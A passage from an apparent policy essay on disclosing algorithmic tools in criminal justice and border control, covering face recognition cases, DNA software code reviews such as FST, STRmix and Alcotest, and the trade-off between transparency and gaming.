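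Prosecutors told the judges that the search was irrelevant, because the informant's tip would have led them to Miles anyway. The state's association of police chiefs said in a brief that the software had "played only a minimal role" (NJSACOP, 2025). The judges unanimously disagreed. They held that prosecutors must identify the software, its version and known error rates, the database and the operator, and show how they used the software, including the image they submitted and any edits. The judges expected this to be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases that involve face recognition. To get the source code, a defendant must first show a particularised need for it, as in *Pickett*. Miles's own lawyer had told the judges that he did not know whether the code would help.

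This is a sensible division. Most of what a defendant needs to challenge a match, such as evidence that the image was doctored or that another candidate ranked higher, contains no trade secret, and even New Jersey's attorney general accepted that disclosing basic facts about a search was prudent. The ruling may persuade courts in other states, but it does not bind them, and it helps only defendants whose lawyers know a search took place.

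The judge who signs a warrant may also not know that police used AI to identify the suspect. In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for allegedly trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued the detective. On 6 November 2026, ID Tech reports, Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. He saw good reason to believe that no one would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio.

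The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, and the detective denies wrongdoing. It is also narrow. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after face recognition led them to put her photograph in a line-up and the victim picked it. According to Michigan Public (2025), a federal judge called her time in jail troubling but dismissed her suit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the reasonable grounds that an arrest requires. So a detective who adds a line-up to the match may be safe from such a suit, even though the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit. In Arteaga's case, too, police followed a face recognition match with a line-up.

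Courts could require detectives to disclose a facial recognition search when they apply for a warrant, so that the judge can decide how much weight to give the identification. An appeal court in Ohio is considering whether police must do this in the case of Qeyeon Tolbert, whose lawyers say Cleveland police hid a Clearview search when they applied for a search warrant. The ACLU of Ohio has filed a brief supporting him.

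### At the border

Criminal defendants can at least ask a judge whether a system was used on them. Border decisions rarely lead to a prosecution, so a traveller or visa applicant may learn what an official decided but never learn that software played a part in it.

The most prominent American example is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the border agency use to photograph a person's face and search government databases. The technology spread from border crossings to streets far inland. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 using leaked emails. According to an internal document the site later obtained, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security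 (DHS), which runs both agencies, deployed the app without the legally required privacy assessments and still had not published them in June 2026.

Another leaked document describes a version for local police, which ICE planned to offer to potentially more than a thousand agencies. An officer would scan a person's face, and the app would compare it with more than 250 million DHS and State Department records. It would then show either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. The person would see the phone but would not necessarily know which database the app had searched or what the result was, so if the result was wrong, she would have to work out why the officer did not believe her.

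Some uses are even harder to notice. Cushing, writing for Techdirt, summarises a September 2026 report by 404 Media on secretive Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial records and other data. The units pass names to local police, who pull these people over even though they are not suspected of any specific crime. The stop looks ordinary to the driver, and if officers find nothing, there is no case in which a lawyer could ask why they chose that car.

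The main official source on such systems is the inventory of AI uses that federal agencies must publish each year. The DHS edition published in January 2026 listed Mobile Fortify and named its supplier as NEC, the company behind the software in *Bridges*. It also indicated that ICE had not finished assessing the app's impact, although officers had been using it since the previous spring. This information was useful, but the department had not volunteered it earlier, and the entry appeared about seven months after the leak. The inventory also lists systems rather than individual searches, so a person cannot use it to find out whether an officer scanned her face. Agencies can also leave out uses that are classified or too sensitive to publish.

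Campaigners in Britain were able to challenge the visa-streaming tool because they knew it existed. The border inspectorate had described it in a public report in 2017, although applicants did not see their own colour ratings. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings cases about technology, argued in a court challenge that the tool discriminated by nationality, and that refusals of people from a "suspect" country helped to justify treating later applicants from there as suspect. The Home Office dropped the tool before a hearing and said it would redesign the process, so no judge decided whether the tool was lawful or whether the Home Office should have told applicants about it.

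The Home Office uses a tool to look for sham marriages. It screens couples who give notice of a wedding when one partner has insecure immigration status, and flags some for investigation. An investigation can extend the usual 28-day wait to 70 days and may involve interviews. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, learned through freedom of information requests that the age gap between the partners is one of the tool's criteria. It also obtained an assessment showing that the tool picked out Greek, Albanian, Bulgarian and Romanian nationals more often than others. But the Home Office withheld several of the criteria on the ground that couples could use them to avoid detection. A couple whose wedding is delayed by an investigation knows about the delay, but has no practical way of showing that the tool wrongly flagged them.

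### Ways to give notice

Governments and courts have tried several remedies, which reach different people:

| Remedy | Example | Who learns of the system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Colorado's 2022 statute on face recognition | Defendants | People who never face a charge |
| Court order | *Miles* in New Jersey | Defendants who ask | Defendants who do not know to ask |
| Police policy | Miami's revised rules | Defendants, if officers comply | No penalty for silence |
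| Public register | DHS inventory | Anyone, in general terms | Individual searches and exempt systems |
| Duty to notify | EU AI Act | The person affected | Exceptions for police |

The most encouraging evidence is for disclosure laws. Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave the Post documents showing that they had disclosed every use of face recognition since the state began requiring disclosure. Arvada is only one department, and it supplied the evidence itself. The Post also found that police in other places with transparency rules either rarely used the software or did not disclose its use. Still, the difference between Arvada and Miami is large enough to matter, and Arvada's disclosures did not require anyone to publish source code.

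A law that covers only an agency's own searches is easy to avoid. Police in Austin and San Francisco got around local bans on face recognition by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them, and Arteaga's match came from another state. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, argues for banning police use because officers keep treating leads as proof, but police can get around a ban in the same way. It would be safer to require prosecutors to disclose any search that contributed to a case, whoever ran it.

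Disclosure also depends on records. After the Post showed Miami police its findings, the department said it would train officers to mention face recognition in every incident report. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires agencies to record all searches and keep the records under the rules on evidence that might clear a defendant. Without such a rule, a police force can break a disclosure law because nobody remembers the search. In *Miles*, the prosecution could not say where its own results had come from. The New Jersey bill that ID Tech mentions would apply earlier, before anyone goes to jail, by limiting the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

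Registers suit border systems better because they do not depend on a prosecution. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, but lets them withhold a record for reasons similar to those in freedom of information law, including harm to immigration control. The rule does not bind local police forces. The Public Law Project has compiled its own register of automated government tools, partly from information that departments had not published. Exemptions tend to cover the tools that people cannot discover for themselves, and the EU goes further by keeping the entire police and border section of its register from the public.

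From December 2027, the EU AI Act will go further than a register by requiring agencies to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. For police work, the Act defers to a 2016 directive, which lets member states delay or omit this information if providing it would obstruct an investigation. A visa office does not normally do police work, so it appears to owe applicants the full notice, even though they cannot look up its tool in the register. It would have to tell applicants that it uses a scoring tool, but not what scores they received.

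## Whether reading source code finds errors that testing misses

In *Miles*, New Jersey's judges required prosecutors to disclose the basic facts of a face recognition search, but made defendants show a need for the source code. That makes sense if code seldom reveals a fault that testing would miss. Lawyers argue the point from past reviews of forensic software, which they sometimes describe wrongly. The best-documented examples are four DNA programs and a breathalyser:

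| Program | Who could read the code | A fault that affected results | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| FST | Defence experts from 2016, everyone from 2017 | It left out some DNA locations without telling the analyst | Defence experts re-ran an old test, then read the code |
| STRmix | Defence experts, three times by 2021 | Slightly wrong ratios for a few mixtures | A lab noticed that two results disagreed |
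| EuroForMix | Everyone | It missed true contributors to some four-person mixtures | Researchers compared it with STRmix |
| Lab Retriever | Everyone | It treated small probabilities as 5% | Researchers ran the simplest possible test |
| Alcotest (breathalyser) | Experts for drivers in a 2007 court case | A wrong final figure after a third breath sample | Experts reviewed the code |

### FST's undisclosed function

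New York City's medical examiner began using FST in April 2011 and almost immediately took it offline. According to Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence*, a lab official later swore that a problem with the mathematics could have skewed results. The lab had part of the program rewritten, ran a "performance check" and returned it to casework by July. It did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved FST. The lab went on to use the program in about 1,350 cases.

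For more than five years the lab refused to let defence experts examine FST, even under a protective order. In 2016, in a gun case against Kevin Johnson, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered it to hand over the code. Nathaniel Adams reviewed it for the defence and found a function that nobody outside the lab knew about.

The function added up the population frequencies of the alleles detected at a DNA location. If the total reached 97% in any one of four ethnic groups, FST left that location out of its calculation. For example, five alleles with frequencies of 30%, 25%, 20%, 14% and 9% add up to 98%, so FST would have left out that location. The lab apparently added the rule to work around a flaw that could push totals above 100%, according to *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019). The published method did not mention the rule, and the program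 did not warn analysts when the rule applied.

Leaving out a location is the same as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. This makes the overall ratio too high if the location is evidence against the suspect being a contributor, and too low if it is evidence for it.

Adams found the function through testing as well as reading the code. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022) quotes an email in which he explains that the defence team ran FST on "Pen B", a sample from the lab's own validation study, and got a different ratio from the one the lab had reported. The team traced the difference to the function, which had dropped three locations with ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. The product of these ratios is about 2.2, so dropping them more than halved the overall ratio for this sample, which favoured the person being compared.

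Testing showed that something was wrong with FST, and reading the code identified the problem. A complete change log might have identified it too. The defence in *Anderson* received a working program and a change log, which together could probably have exposed FST's function as well. But the New York lab had refused to share either the program or the code.

Caproni's protective order kept most of this from the public until October 2017, when she lifted it at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. The lab did not oppose the request, and ProPublica published the code. The lab had replaced FST at the start of the year but still defended the science behind it.

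### How much the function mattered

Once the code was public, Matthews and colleagues could run FST with and without the function on the 439 mixtures from the lab's validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them, or 24%. It changed the lab's verbal rating of the evidence, such as "strong" or "moderate" support, in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with people whose DNA was in the mixture. Three true contributors went from included to excluded, and one went from excluded to included.

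The researchers then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. With the function on, five results that had correctly excluded someone became false inclusions, and four false inclusions became correct exclusions. Another false inclusion became neutral, so there were 23 false inclusions with or without the function. None of the new false inclusions had a ratio above 100, so a jury would have heard fairly weak evidence.

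Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function pushed ratios towards false inclusion for innocent people and lowered them for true contributors. In *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020) built a near copy of FST's model and found a more mixed pattern in three-person mixtures. On average, dropping a location with six alleles favoured the suspect, and dropping one with five worked against him. Suspects with rare alleles usually benefited, while those with common ones were often disadvantaged. Two of the paper's authors helped to develop STRmix, whose team argues that code review rarely finds faults, but their result is consistent with what happened to Pen B.

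The change therefore probably had little effect on most cases, but the lab's conduct is harder to excuse. Its assistant director swore in 2017 that the change did not need the state commission's approval because it "did not affect the methodology of the program". It altered the calculation for almost a quarter of the lab's own test mixtures, so it did affect the methodology.

### STRmix's faults

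STRmix's developers publish a list of coding faults that affected the program's likelihood ratios. The list, *Summary of miscodes*, had fifteen entries by May 2024. Buckleton and colleagues, who develop the program, report that users or developers noticed three of the first fourteen because a result looked odd, and found the other eleven by separately repeating parts of the calculation and comparing the answers. Independent code reviewers found none of the fourteen, and the three defence inspections carried out by 2021 missed faults that were in the program at the time.

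The best-known fault came to light in December 2014, when Queensland's state laboratory noticed that STRmix gave one person slightly different ratios depending on whether an analyst compared him directly or through a database search. The developers released a corrected version within two weeks. Queensland found 60 affected cases and, by the developers' 2022 count, the reported ratio changed slightly in 23 of them. The developers think a code reviewer would not have found this fault and testers would probably have missed it too.

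This record is good evidence that testing works, but weaker evidence that code review does not. Many laboratories have used STRmix for years, while Adams had 30 hours with its code and is not allowed to say what he found. The number of faults each method found partly reflects how much time people spent on it.

Some faults on the list also look easier to find by reading the code than by testing. STRmix uses random sampling, and each run needs a starting number. Early versions produced this number by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and one in the morning the hour is zero, so the product was zero and every run began from the same point. A programmer reading that line might well notice the problem, but a tester would have to run the same analysis twice in that hour and wonder why the results agreed so closely.

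Another fault arose when a count exceeded about 2.15 billion, the largest number the program could store. The developers corrected it, then accidentally undid the correction while making the code more efficient. Most affected runs stopped with an error message, but a few could have finished and wrongly excluded a true contributor. An independent reviewer comparing versions of the code might have seen that the correction was gone, and so might a tester who reran the old test after every update.

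### Open code that nobody reads

The DNA analysis programs EuroForMix and Lab Retriever are open source, so anyone could have looked for errors in their code. In 2021 researchers ran EuroForMix and STRmix on the same four-person mixtures. For one true contributor, STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of about 60 quintillion, while EuroForMix gave about 1 in 56, which wrongly suggested that he had not contributed. The researchers found a DNA location where the right answer was visible by eye, and EuroForMix's lead developer then found the mistake in the code. Correcting it changed the ratio more than a thousandfold in 9 of 52 comparisons with true contributors.

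Buckleton and colleagues say they struggled to understand the mistake even after the developer directed them to the relevant lines of code. They also found two faults in Lab Retriever by running it on a clean sample from one person, the simplest case. Kirk Lohmueller, one of the scientists behind that program, told the Superior Court of Washington for King County in the *Fair* case that he had never looked at its source code.

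Publishing a program's source code therefore lets people check it but gives them no reason to. A defence expert has a client and a specific result to challenge, so a review under a protective order may be more thorough than the checking that public code receives over years. Publication did help with FST, because it let Matthews and colleagues switch the function off and measure the difference.

### Errors in the *Pickett* opinion

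The New Jersey appellate judges who opened TrueAllele's code in *Pickett* relied heavily on the examples of FST and STRmix, but they got part of STRmix's history wrong. They wrote that analysts discovered STRmix's errors after a court forced its developers to reveal the code in 2015, and that independent analysts who reviewed the code found false results in sixty cases. Queensland's laboratory had noticed the fault in 2014 without reviewing the code, and most of the sixty reported ratios did not change. STRmix's developers responded to the ruling that Queensland had corrected its statements before any of the cases reached court. Later in the opinion, the judges conceded that testing had found STRmix's errors first.

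The opinion is also wrong to say that FST had been "overestimating the likelihood of guilt", because the software overestimated some ratios and underestimated others. It is right that access to the code proved crucial, although the defence's re-run of Pen B came first. These mistakes weaken the opinion's evidence that reading code finds errors, but they do not defeat its argument that a defendant should be able to check. STRmix's developers agree with that argument, though they expect reviewers to find poor programming practice more often than faults.

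### *State v. Chun*

The best example of code review finding an error that testing had missed is the Alcotest, a breathalyser that New Jersey police adopted in the 2000s. Its maker, Draeger, at first refused to release the source code. The state's contract also prohibited "reverse engineering" tests of the device, according to Seton Hall Law's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*.

Twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest, and the New Jersey Supreme Court appointed a retired judge to investigate. After four months of testimony, he concluded in February 2007 that it was reliable, subject to some changes. He didn't have the code, so he had to rely on tests of whether the machine correctly measured samples with a known alcohol content. Draeger then joined the case, and in *State v. Chun* (2007) the court let the drivers have the code analysed at their own expense.

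That review found a buffer overflow, which happens when a program writes more data into a section of memory than the section can hold. The Alcotest normally takes two breath samples and measures each in two ways. If the readings are too far apart, it takes a third sample, and the overflow could then make it report the wrong final figure. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) explains that the device still printed every individual reading correctly.

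A tester could have caught the error by comparing the final figure with the printed readings, but only in a test with three samples. Such tests were unusually rare because the state had doubled the permitted gap between readings. No number of tests of the machine's basic accuracy would have revealed the problem.

The review also found that someone had disabled the software feature that shut the Alcotest down after a catastrophic error. Most experts thought the machine would freeze after such an error, so the court did not reject past results, but it ordered the feature restored. A defence expert reported thousands of further programming errors, which the judges dismissed as matters of style or theory because nobody had shown that they affected a result.

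The court allowed prosecutors to use Alcotest results on several conditions, including these:

- The state had to recalculate every result based on three samples, using a corrective formula.
- Only Draeger could change the software, and every printout had to show which version produced it.
- The state had to give the public detailed notice of any change to the software.
- Draeger had to offer defence lawyers training on the device at a reasonable cost.

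This outcome was sensible because the judges corrected the one fault that could produce a wrong result and kept the evidence it had not affected. The rules on versions and notice also dealt with the New York lab's main failing, which was changing a program without telling anyone.

Finding a fault did not guarantee a prompt correction. In 2013 lawyers for drivers told the court that the state had not made the required software changes, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013). The judges rejected their challenge and again held the test reliable. In 2018 the court accepted that calibrating the machines without a properly certified thermometer made their results unreliable. That fault was in the machines' maintenance, so neither a code review nor a test of a well-maintained machine would have found it.

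### How many tests it takes to see a rare fault

A simple calculation shows why testers can miss a fault like Queensland's. When the developers reviewed more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand, they found that this fault had occurred in only 22. If it affects 22 in 20,000 cases, the chance that a single random test misses it is 0.9989, and the chance that *n* tests all miss it is 0.9989 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, that figure must fall to 0.05:

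n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9989) ≈ 2,700

A validation study of 439 mixtures, like New York's, would have only a 38% chance of including an affected case. The tester would also have to recognise that the answer was wrong, which is difficult when the fault changes the ratio only slightly. STRmix had contributed to more than 690,000 cases by March 2025, and a fault this rare would still have affected about 760 of them if nobody had corrected it.

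Testers can find faults much more easily if they know which cases to try. The Queensland fault was more likely when analysts overestimated the number of people in a mixture, which the developers had wrongly suggested was safer than underestimating it. If the fault had appeared in one in twenty mixtures of that kind, 59 tests would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. Reading the code can help testers choose such cases. The reader only needs to find an unusual condition that the validation study never tried, not prove that a line is wrong.

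Laboratories' own testing is often less demanding than this. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five laboratories' validation reports with the American standard for this type of software. All five laboratories could claim to comply, yet none used the errors it had observed to set limits on when analysts should use the program. The reports also left out details that outsiders would need to check the laboratories' claims. Adams and Dan Krane, who co-wrote the paper, have testified for defendants, but readers can check its criticism against the published reports.

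Such limits matter because some federal judges have excluded DNA results from samples unlike those the laboratory had used in validation. If a laboratory sets no limits, it is harder for a judge to tell whether a sample is too different from the validated ones. In *Anderson*, the trial judge counted compliance with the same standard in TrueAllele's favour.

### How many errors the code might contain

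The defence in *Anderson* cited a rate of six errors per thousand lines of code. At that rate, TrueAllele's 170,000 lines would contain 1,020 errors, but the count doesn't show whether any of them matters. An error might misspell a message on the screen, affect a feature that nobody uses, or change a ratio from 11.5 trillion to 11.4 trillion.

Source code can have many faults that don't affect its results. The defence expert alleged thousands of faults in the Alcotest's code, but the court found only one that could produce an incorrect report.

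The estimate also shows that a short review covers little of the code. An expert who works for 200 hours at 200 lines an hour, at a cost of about $40,000, would read 40,000 lines, or 24% of TrueAllele. If the program contains one serious error and the expert reads at random, the expert has about a one in four chance of reaching it and could still overlook it. Krane told the court in *Fair* that a comprehensive review would need at least a dozen software engineers, though he thought even 40 hours might reveal something important.

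An expert would start with the parts of the code that handle the defendant's type of sample, which improves the odds of finding a relevant error. Even so, a short review that finds nothing is weak evidence that the program is sound.

### Code review with AI tools

These limits matter less if software can do much of the reading. AI models can now find flaws in software and write proofs that a computer can check, according to the AI company Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). This work used to take experts years. A test shows what a program does with one input, while a proof can cover every input up to a certain size.

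Analysts can use source code to prove that a program cannot crash by misusing memory. Such a proof can rule out a buffer overflow like the Alcotest's. It is harder to prove that a DNA program calculates the right likelihood ratio, because somebody must first write down exactly what the program should calculate. TrueAllele's published mathematics would be a starting point for that description.

The result of a proof also depends on which description the code is checked against. A proof could have shown that FST did what its programmers intended, including dropping locations. Only a comparison with the lab's published method would have exposed the function that dropped them.

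An expert who may only read the code by eye can't use any of this. Cybergenetics' terms in *Pickett* let experts take handwritten notes but not run the code, and the experts in *Ellis* received a copy that was missing components they needed to build the program. An AI tool could still point out suspicious lines in incomplete code if the expert could install it, but someone would have to run the program to confirm that those lines cause wrong results.

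Vendors will reasonably object to sending their code to an AI company's servers. A court could instead let the expert run an AI model on the vendor's offline, stand-alone computer. The expert could choose the tool and the questions, and the code would never leave the room. This would protect the vendor about as well as limiting the expert to pen and paper, and give the defence a far more thorough review.

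AI tools could also produce long lists of supposed errors, and judges might dismiss them all, as the New Jersey court did with the thousands in *Chun*. It would be better for courts to ask the expert to show, for each important claim, a sample on which the program gives a wrong answer. AI tools can help construct those samples, but the expert would again need a version of the program that runs. It would be unfair to demand this proof from an expert who is only allowed to read the source code.

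### Trained neural networks

Reading the source code of a face recognition system reveals much less, because the code does not include the trained weights. Two systems with identical code can make very different mistakes if their developers trained them on different photographs.

The National Physical Laboratory found the bias in Cognitec's software by testing alone. A code reviewer would probably not have found a line that treated Black women differently, and nobody can tell from reading a network's millions of weights which people it will confuse. An AI tool that checks the code for bugs would not solve this, because a network can run exactly as its programmers intended and still identify the wrong person.

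The ordinary software around the network is worth reading, however. It crops and resizes photographs, applies the match threshold, decides how many candidates an officer sees and records the search. A rule like FST's could easily be hidden there. For example, the software might leave out poor-quality photographs without telling the officer, so the culprit never appears among the candidates. A defence expert with limited time should read this part of the code and rely on tests to judge the network.

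## Whether disclosure helps evaders or harms vendors

An expert can look for a hidden rule like FST's only if she has access to the software. Agencies refuse access because they think criminals who knew how a system worked could evade it, and vendors refuse because they think competitors would copy it. Both harms are possible, but how likely they are depends on what the system measures and who would see it.

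### When knowing a rule helps someone beat it

Customs officers can't see inside every suitcase, so risk-scoring systems rely on proxies, or traits that tend to accompany smuggling. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as deliberately changing what a system measures without changing what it is meant to detect. Strapping a fitness tracker to a dog, for example, raises the owner's health score without improving their health. Taking up running also raises the score, but it isn't gaming because the runner gets healthier.

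Bambauer and Zarsky discuss guidance that told American highway police how to spot drug couriers. Officers were to look for fast-food bags, air fresheners and a key ring with only one key, which suggests a borrowed or rented car. Traffickers who learned the list could tell their drivers to tidy the car and add some keys. Removing the smell of the drugs would be much harder, which is why police also use dogs. Bambauer and Zarsky add that major traffickers probably know more than innocent travellers about where police stop cars, so secrecy may mainly keep innocent travellers uninformed.

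Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that governments and companies overstate the danger. In their view, disclosure helps someone cheat a system only under these conditions:

- The proxy has only a loose connection to what the agency wants to know.
- The person can change the feature that the system measures.
- The change is worth its cost, including anything the person gives up by making it.
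- The person knows enough about how the system combines features to change the right ones together.

Disclosing how a system works may not help evaders much if avoiding detection means giving up part of what makes their method work. Suppose traffickers learned that a system treats buying a plane ticket with cash at the last minute as a sign of drug trafficking. A trafficker could book two weeks ahead with a credit card instead. But he may have used cash to avoid leaving records, and he may not know two weeks ahead when the drugs will be ready.

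Partial disclosure also makes cheating less worthwhile than full disclosure does. In an invented example, a courier earns £10,000 if he gets through and loses £40,000 if officers catch him, a difference of £50,000. If changing how he books would cut his chance of being caught from 20% to 5%, the change is worth 15% of £50,000, or £7,500. Suppose he knows only that the system considers bookings, and thinks there is a one in five chance that his change is the right one. The change is then worth £1,500 to him. If it costs £2,000, he will make it only if he knows the exact rule.

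Some people respond to a disclosed rule in harmless ways. A visa applicant who learns that a steady job lowers her risk score, and then finds one, may also have less reason to overstay.

Cofone and Strandburg think complex machine-learning systems are especially hard to game, because a person would have to change many features at once. That is persuasive for a single visa applicant but less so for a trafficking organisation, which can spread the cost over hundreds of trips. The legal scholar William Stuntz, whom they quote as an opponent of disclosure, wrote that the most dangerous terrorists are "smart and well-motivated". A £2,000 cost will not deter an attacker who doesn't care about money. The risk of gaming therefore depends on whom the system is looking for as well as on what it measures.

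### Four systems compared

| System | What the person could change | What the change would cost | Risk from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA program | Nothing, once the lab has the sample | Not applicable | Very low, even for source code |
| Face recognition model | Their appearance, but not easily their face | Covering the face may attract attention | Low for test results, higher for the weights |
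| Visa risk score | Some answers on the form, but not age or nationality | Little for a false answer that nobody checks, a lot for a real job or income | Low for fixed features, higher for the weight given to unchecked answers |
| Air-passenger profile | Booking and travel habits | Often little, unless the habit serves the crime | High for exact criteria |

The argument that disclosure helps evaders is very weak for DNA software. Criminals already know that they leave DNA behind, and TrueAllele's source code would not help them leave less of it. A court that keeps the code secret therefore has to justify its decision by the vendor's commercial interest. Face recognition is different because a skilled attacker could use the weights to find images that the model misreads.

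For visa scores, the features that applicants cannot change are the safest to disclose and often the most important for the public to know. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of an employer that prefers tall people for restocking shelves. A 5'1" candidate who learns this can't make herself taller, but she can point out that short people are better at stocking the lower shelves. Similarly, applicants could not change their nationality to suit the Home Office's traffic-light tool, but campaigners who knew that it used nationality could argue that it discriminated.

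Agencies could also make their systems harder to game by relying more on features that people cannot change, a countermeasure Bambauer and Zarsky describe. At the border, this would often mean giving more weight to nationality or age, which would make the system more likely to discriminate.

### Error rates and exact criteria

Publishing how often a system is wrong is much less risky than publishing its rules. Learning that a face recognition system wrongly flags Black women more often than white men would not help a fugitive hide. The rate at which a system misses people is more sensitive. If an agency admitted that its software flagged only 11% of smugglers, as in the earlier example of a border audit, more people might try smuggling. But the figure would not help them avoid detection, because it doesn't tell them what to change. Miss rates for each airport would help them choose an airport,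 so an agency could reasonably publish the overall rate and keep the local ones secret.

Agencies can disclose several other things without giving away exact criteria. Cofone and Strandburg recommend disclosing what the system tries to predict, since nobody can exploit that choice. Their example is a parole tool that is supposed to predict violent crime but predicts any rearrest. A visa agency could similarly disclose whether its tool predicts overstaying or merely whether officials refused similar people in the past. An agency could usually also list the features a system uses without their weights. Canadian banks publish the measures they use to assess mortgage applicants, and Cofone and Strandburg see no sign of gaming, because income and employment are hard to fake. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that useful transparency must also cover the data used to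 train a system.

Officials sometimes withhold far more information than the risk of evasion could justify. A Baltimore County police spokesperson said the department could not disclose even the legal requirements for using stingrays, devices that locate mobile phones, because that might reveal how officers used them. Knowing whether police need a warrant seems unlikely to help anyone hide a phone. The American Freedom of Information Act makes such refusals easier by letting agencies withhold law enforcement guidelines if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law."

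Cofone and Strandburg suggest one reason for this caution. Weak proxies are the easiest to game, so an agency that uses them can truthfully say that disclosure would help evaders. But keeping the proxies secret also stops the public from finding out that they are weak. The agency could instead look for better proxies, which would make the system more accurate and harder to cheat.

Secrecy is not complete protection either, because people can sometimes learn about hidden criteria by probing a system from outside.

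Both articles rely on examples, and neither measures how often people evade a system after its rules become public. Agencies could collect this evidence. If officers kept finding drugs on people who matched a criterion after it leaked, the leak did little harm. If they found drugs much less often, that would support the case for secrecy, although traffickers might have changed their habits for other reasons. Without such records, a court has to rely largely on an official's prediction of what disclosure would do.

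### The EU's passenger-data ruling

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU made a detailed attempt to turn these distinctions into law. The case concerned a 2016 directive that requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to a police unit in each country. The unit compares the data with lists of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria", rules meant to identify travellers who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A member of staff must review every match before the unit passes it on. A Belgian human rights group argued that the system violated fundamental rights. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

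They gave different people different levels of access to the criteria:

- **The traveller, before going to court.** Officials do not have to show her the criteria or the programs that apply them. But she must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to bring a case, for example because she suspects discrimination. The same applies to the criteria that staff use when they review a match.
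- **The court.** If she brings a case, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the exact criteria and how the programs operate.
- **The traveller, once in court.** She must be able to examine the same material, except where there is a threat to state security.
- **Data protection officials.** The police unit's own data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national regulator may inspect them.

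This is a sensible compromise, because air-passenger criteria are among the easiest to game. The judges held that the criteria may not rely, directly or indirectly, on characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion, and said that police units could look instead at how people prepare for and make their journeys. Travellers can change those habits, so the fairer criteria are easier to game, which gives the police a stronger reason to keep the details secret.

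The explanation people get before going to court is the weakest part. A general description of how the rules work might not tell an innocent traveller which of her habits caused the match, and she has to sue to find out. The state-security exception could also cover many of the terrorism cases where a mistake would do the most damage, although a judge would still see the criteria.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that criteria a system rewrites for itself are not "pre-determined", which the directive requires them to be. It added that if nobody can tell why a program flagged someone, staff cannot properly review the match and the traveller cannot effectively challenge it in court.

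The first reason would not exclude a model that developers train once and then leave unchanged. The second might, if nobody can explain the model's results. Either way, the ruling makes it harder for police to use great complexity and frequent rule changes, two defences against gaming that Bambauer and Zarsky associate with machine learning. The judges accepted some extra risk of evasion so that humans could check the results. Their decision interprets only the passenger-data directive, so it does not directly settle what a visa office must disclose.

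### Whether reviews have led to leaks

A defence review could cost a vendor money if an expert leaked the code, a rival used what the expert had learned, or customers left. In Martell Chubbs's case, prosecutors said that disclosing TrueAllele's code would be "financially devastating" to its maker, Cybergenetics.

The closest thing to a documented leak involves Draeger, which makes the Alcotest breathalyser. Experts who had examined the code of a Draeger device used in Washington State wrote a preliminary report, which was distributed to defence lawyers at a conference in 2017. Draeger sent a cease-and-desist letter. It told ZDNet (2018) that it believed one expert had used the code in violation of a protective order, and that it had "worked with the expert to resolve the issue." According to Techdirt's *Researchers Find Breathalyzers To Be Just More Faulty Cop Tech* (2018), the report did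 not include any source code. If an expert did breach the order, lawyers learned about possible faults without competitors getting code to copy.

Draeger kept the Washington State Patrol as a customer. In June 2021 it delivered new software that the agency had ordered to address nine areas for improvement, and the agency's *Breath Test Program Technical Manual* (2023) still covered the device. New Jersey was also still using the Alcotest in 2013, six years after experts reviewed its code.

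The lack of a confirmed leak is some evidence that protective orders work, since a vendor that had suffered one would have good reason to tell the next judge. But there have been few reviews. Even if ten reviews had produced no leaks, the true risk could be as high as 26% per review, because at that rate ten reviews without a leak would happen about 5% of the time. A leak of know-how would also be hard to detect, because an expert who later worked on a rival program might use an idea from the code without copying any of it.

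### Whether openness costs sales

The American market for DNA software allows a rough comparison between a company that resists access to its code and one that grants some. Cybergenetics refused to show the code for its TrueAllele software to the expert for Billy Ray Johnson, whom a California court sentenced to life without parole in 2015, even under a protective order. According to Ram, nobody outside the company had examined the code by 2018. Siems and colleagues found that states that adopted TrueAllele early tended to keep it, but that most later adopters chose STRmix, whose developers give defence experts some access to its code, and that more states used STRmix than TrueAllele by 2022.

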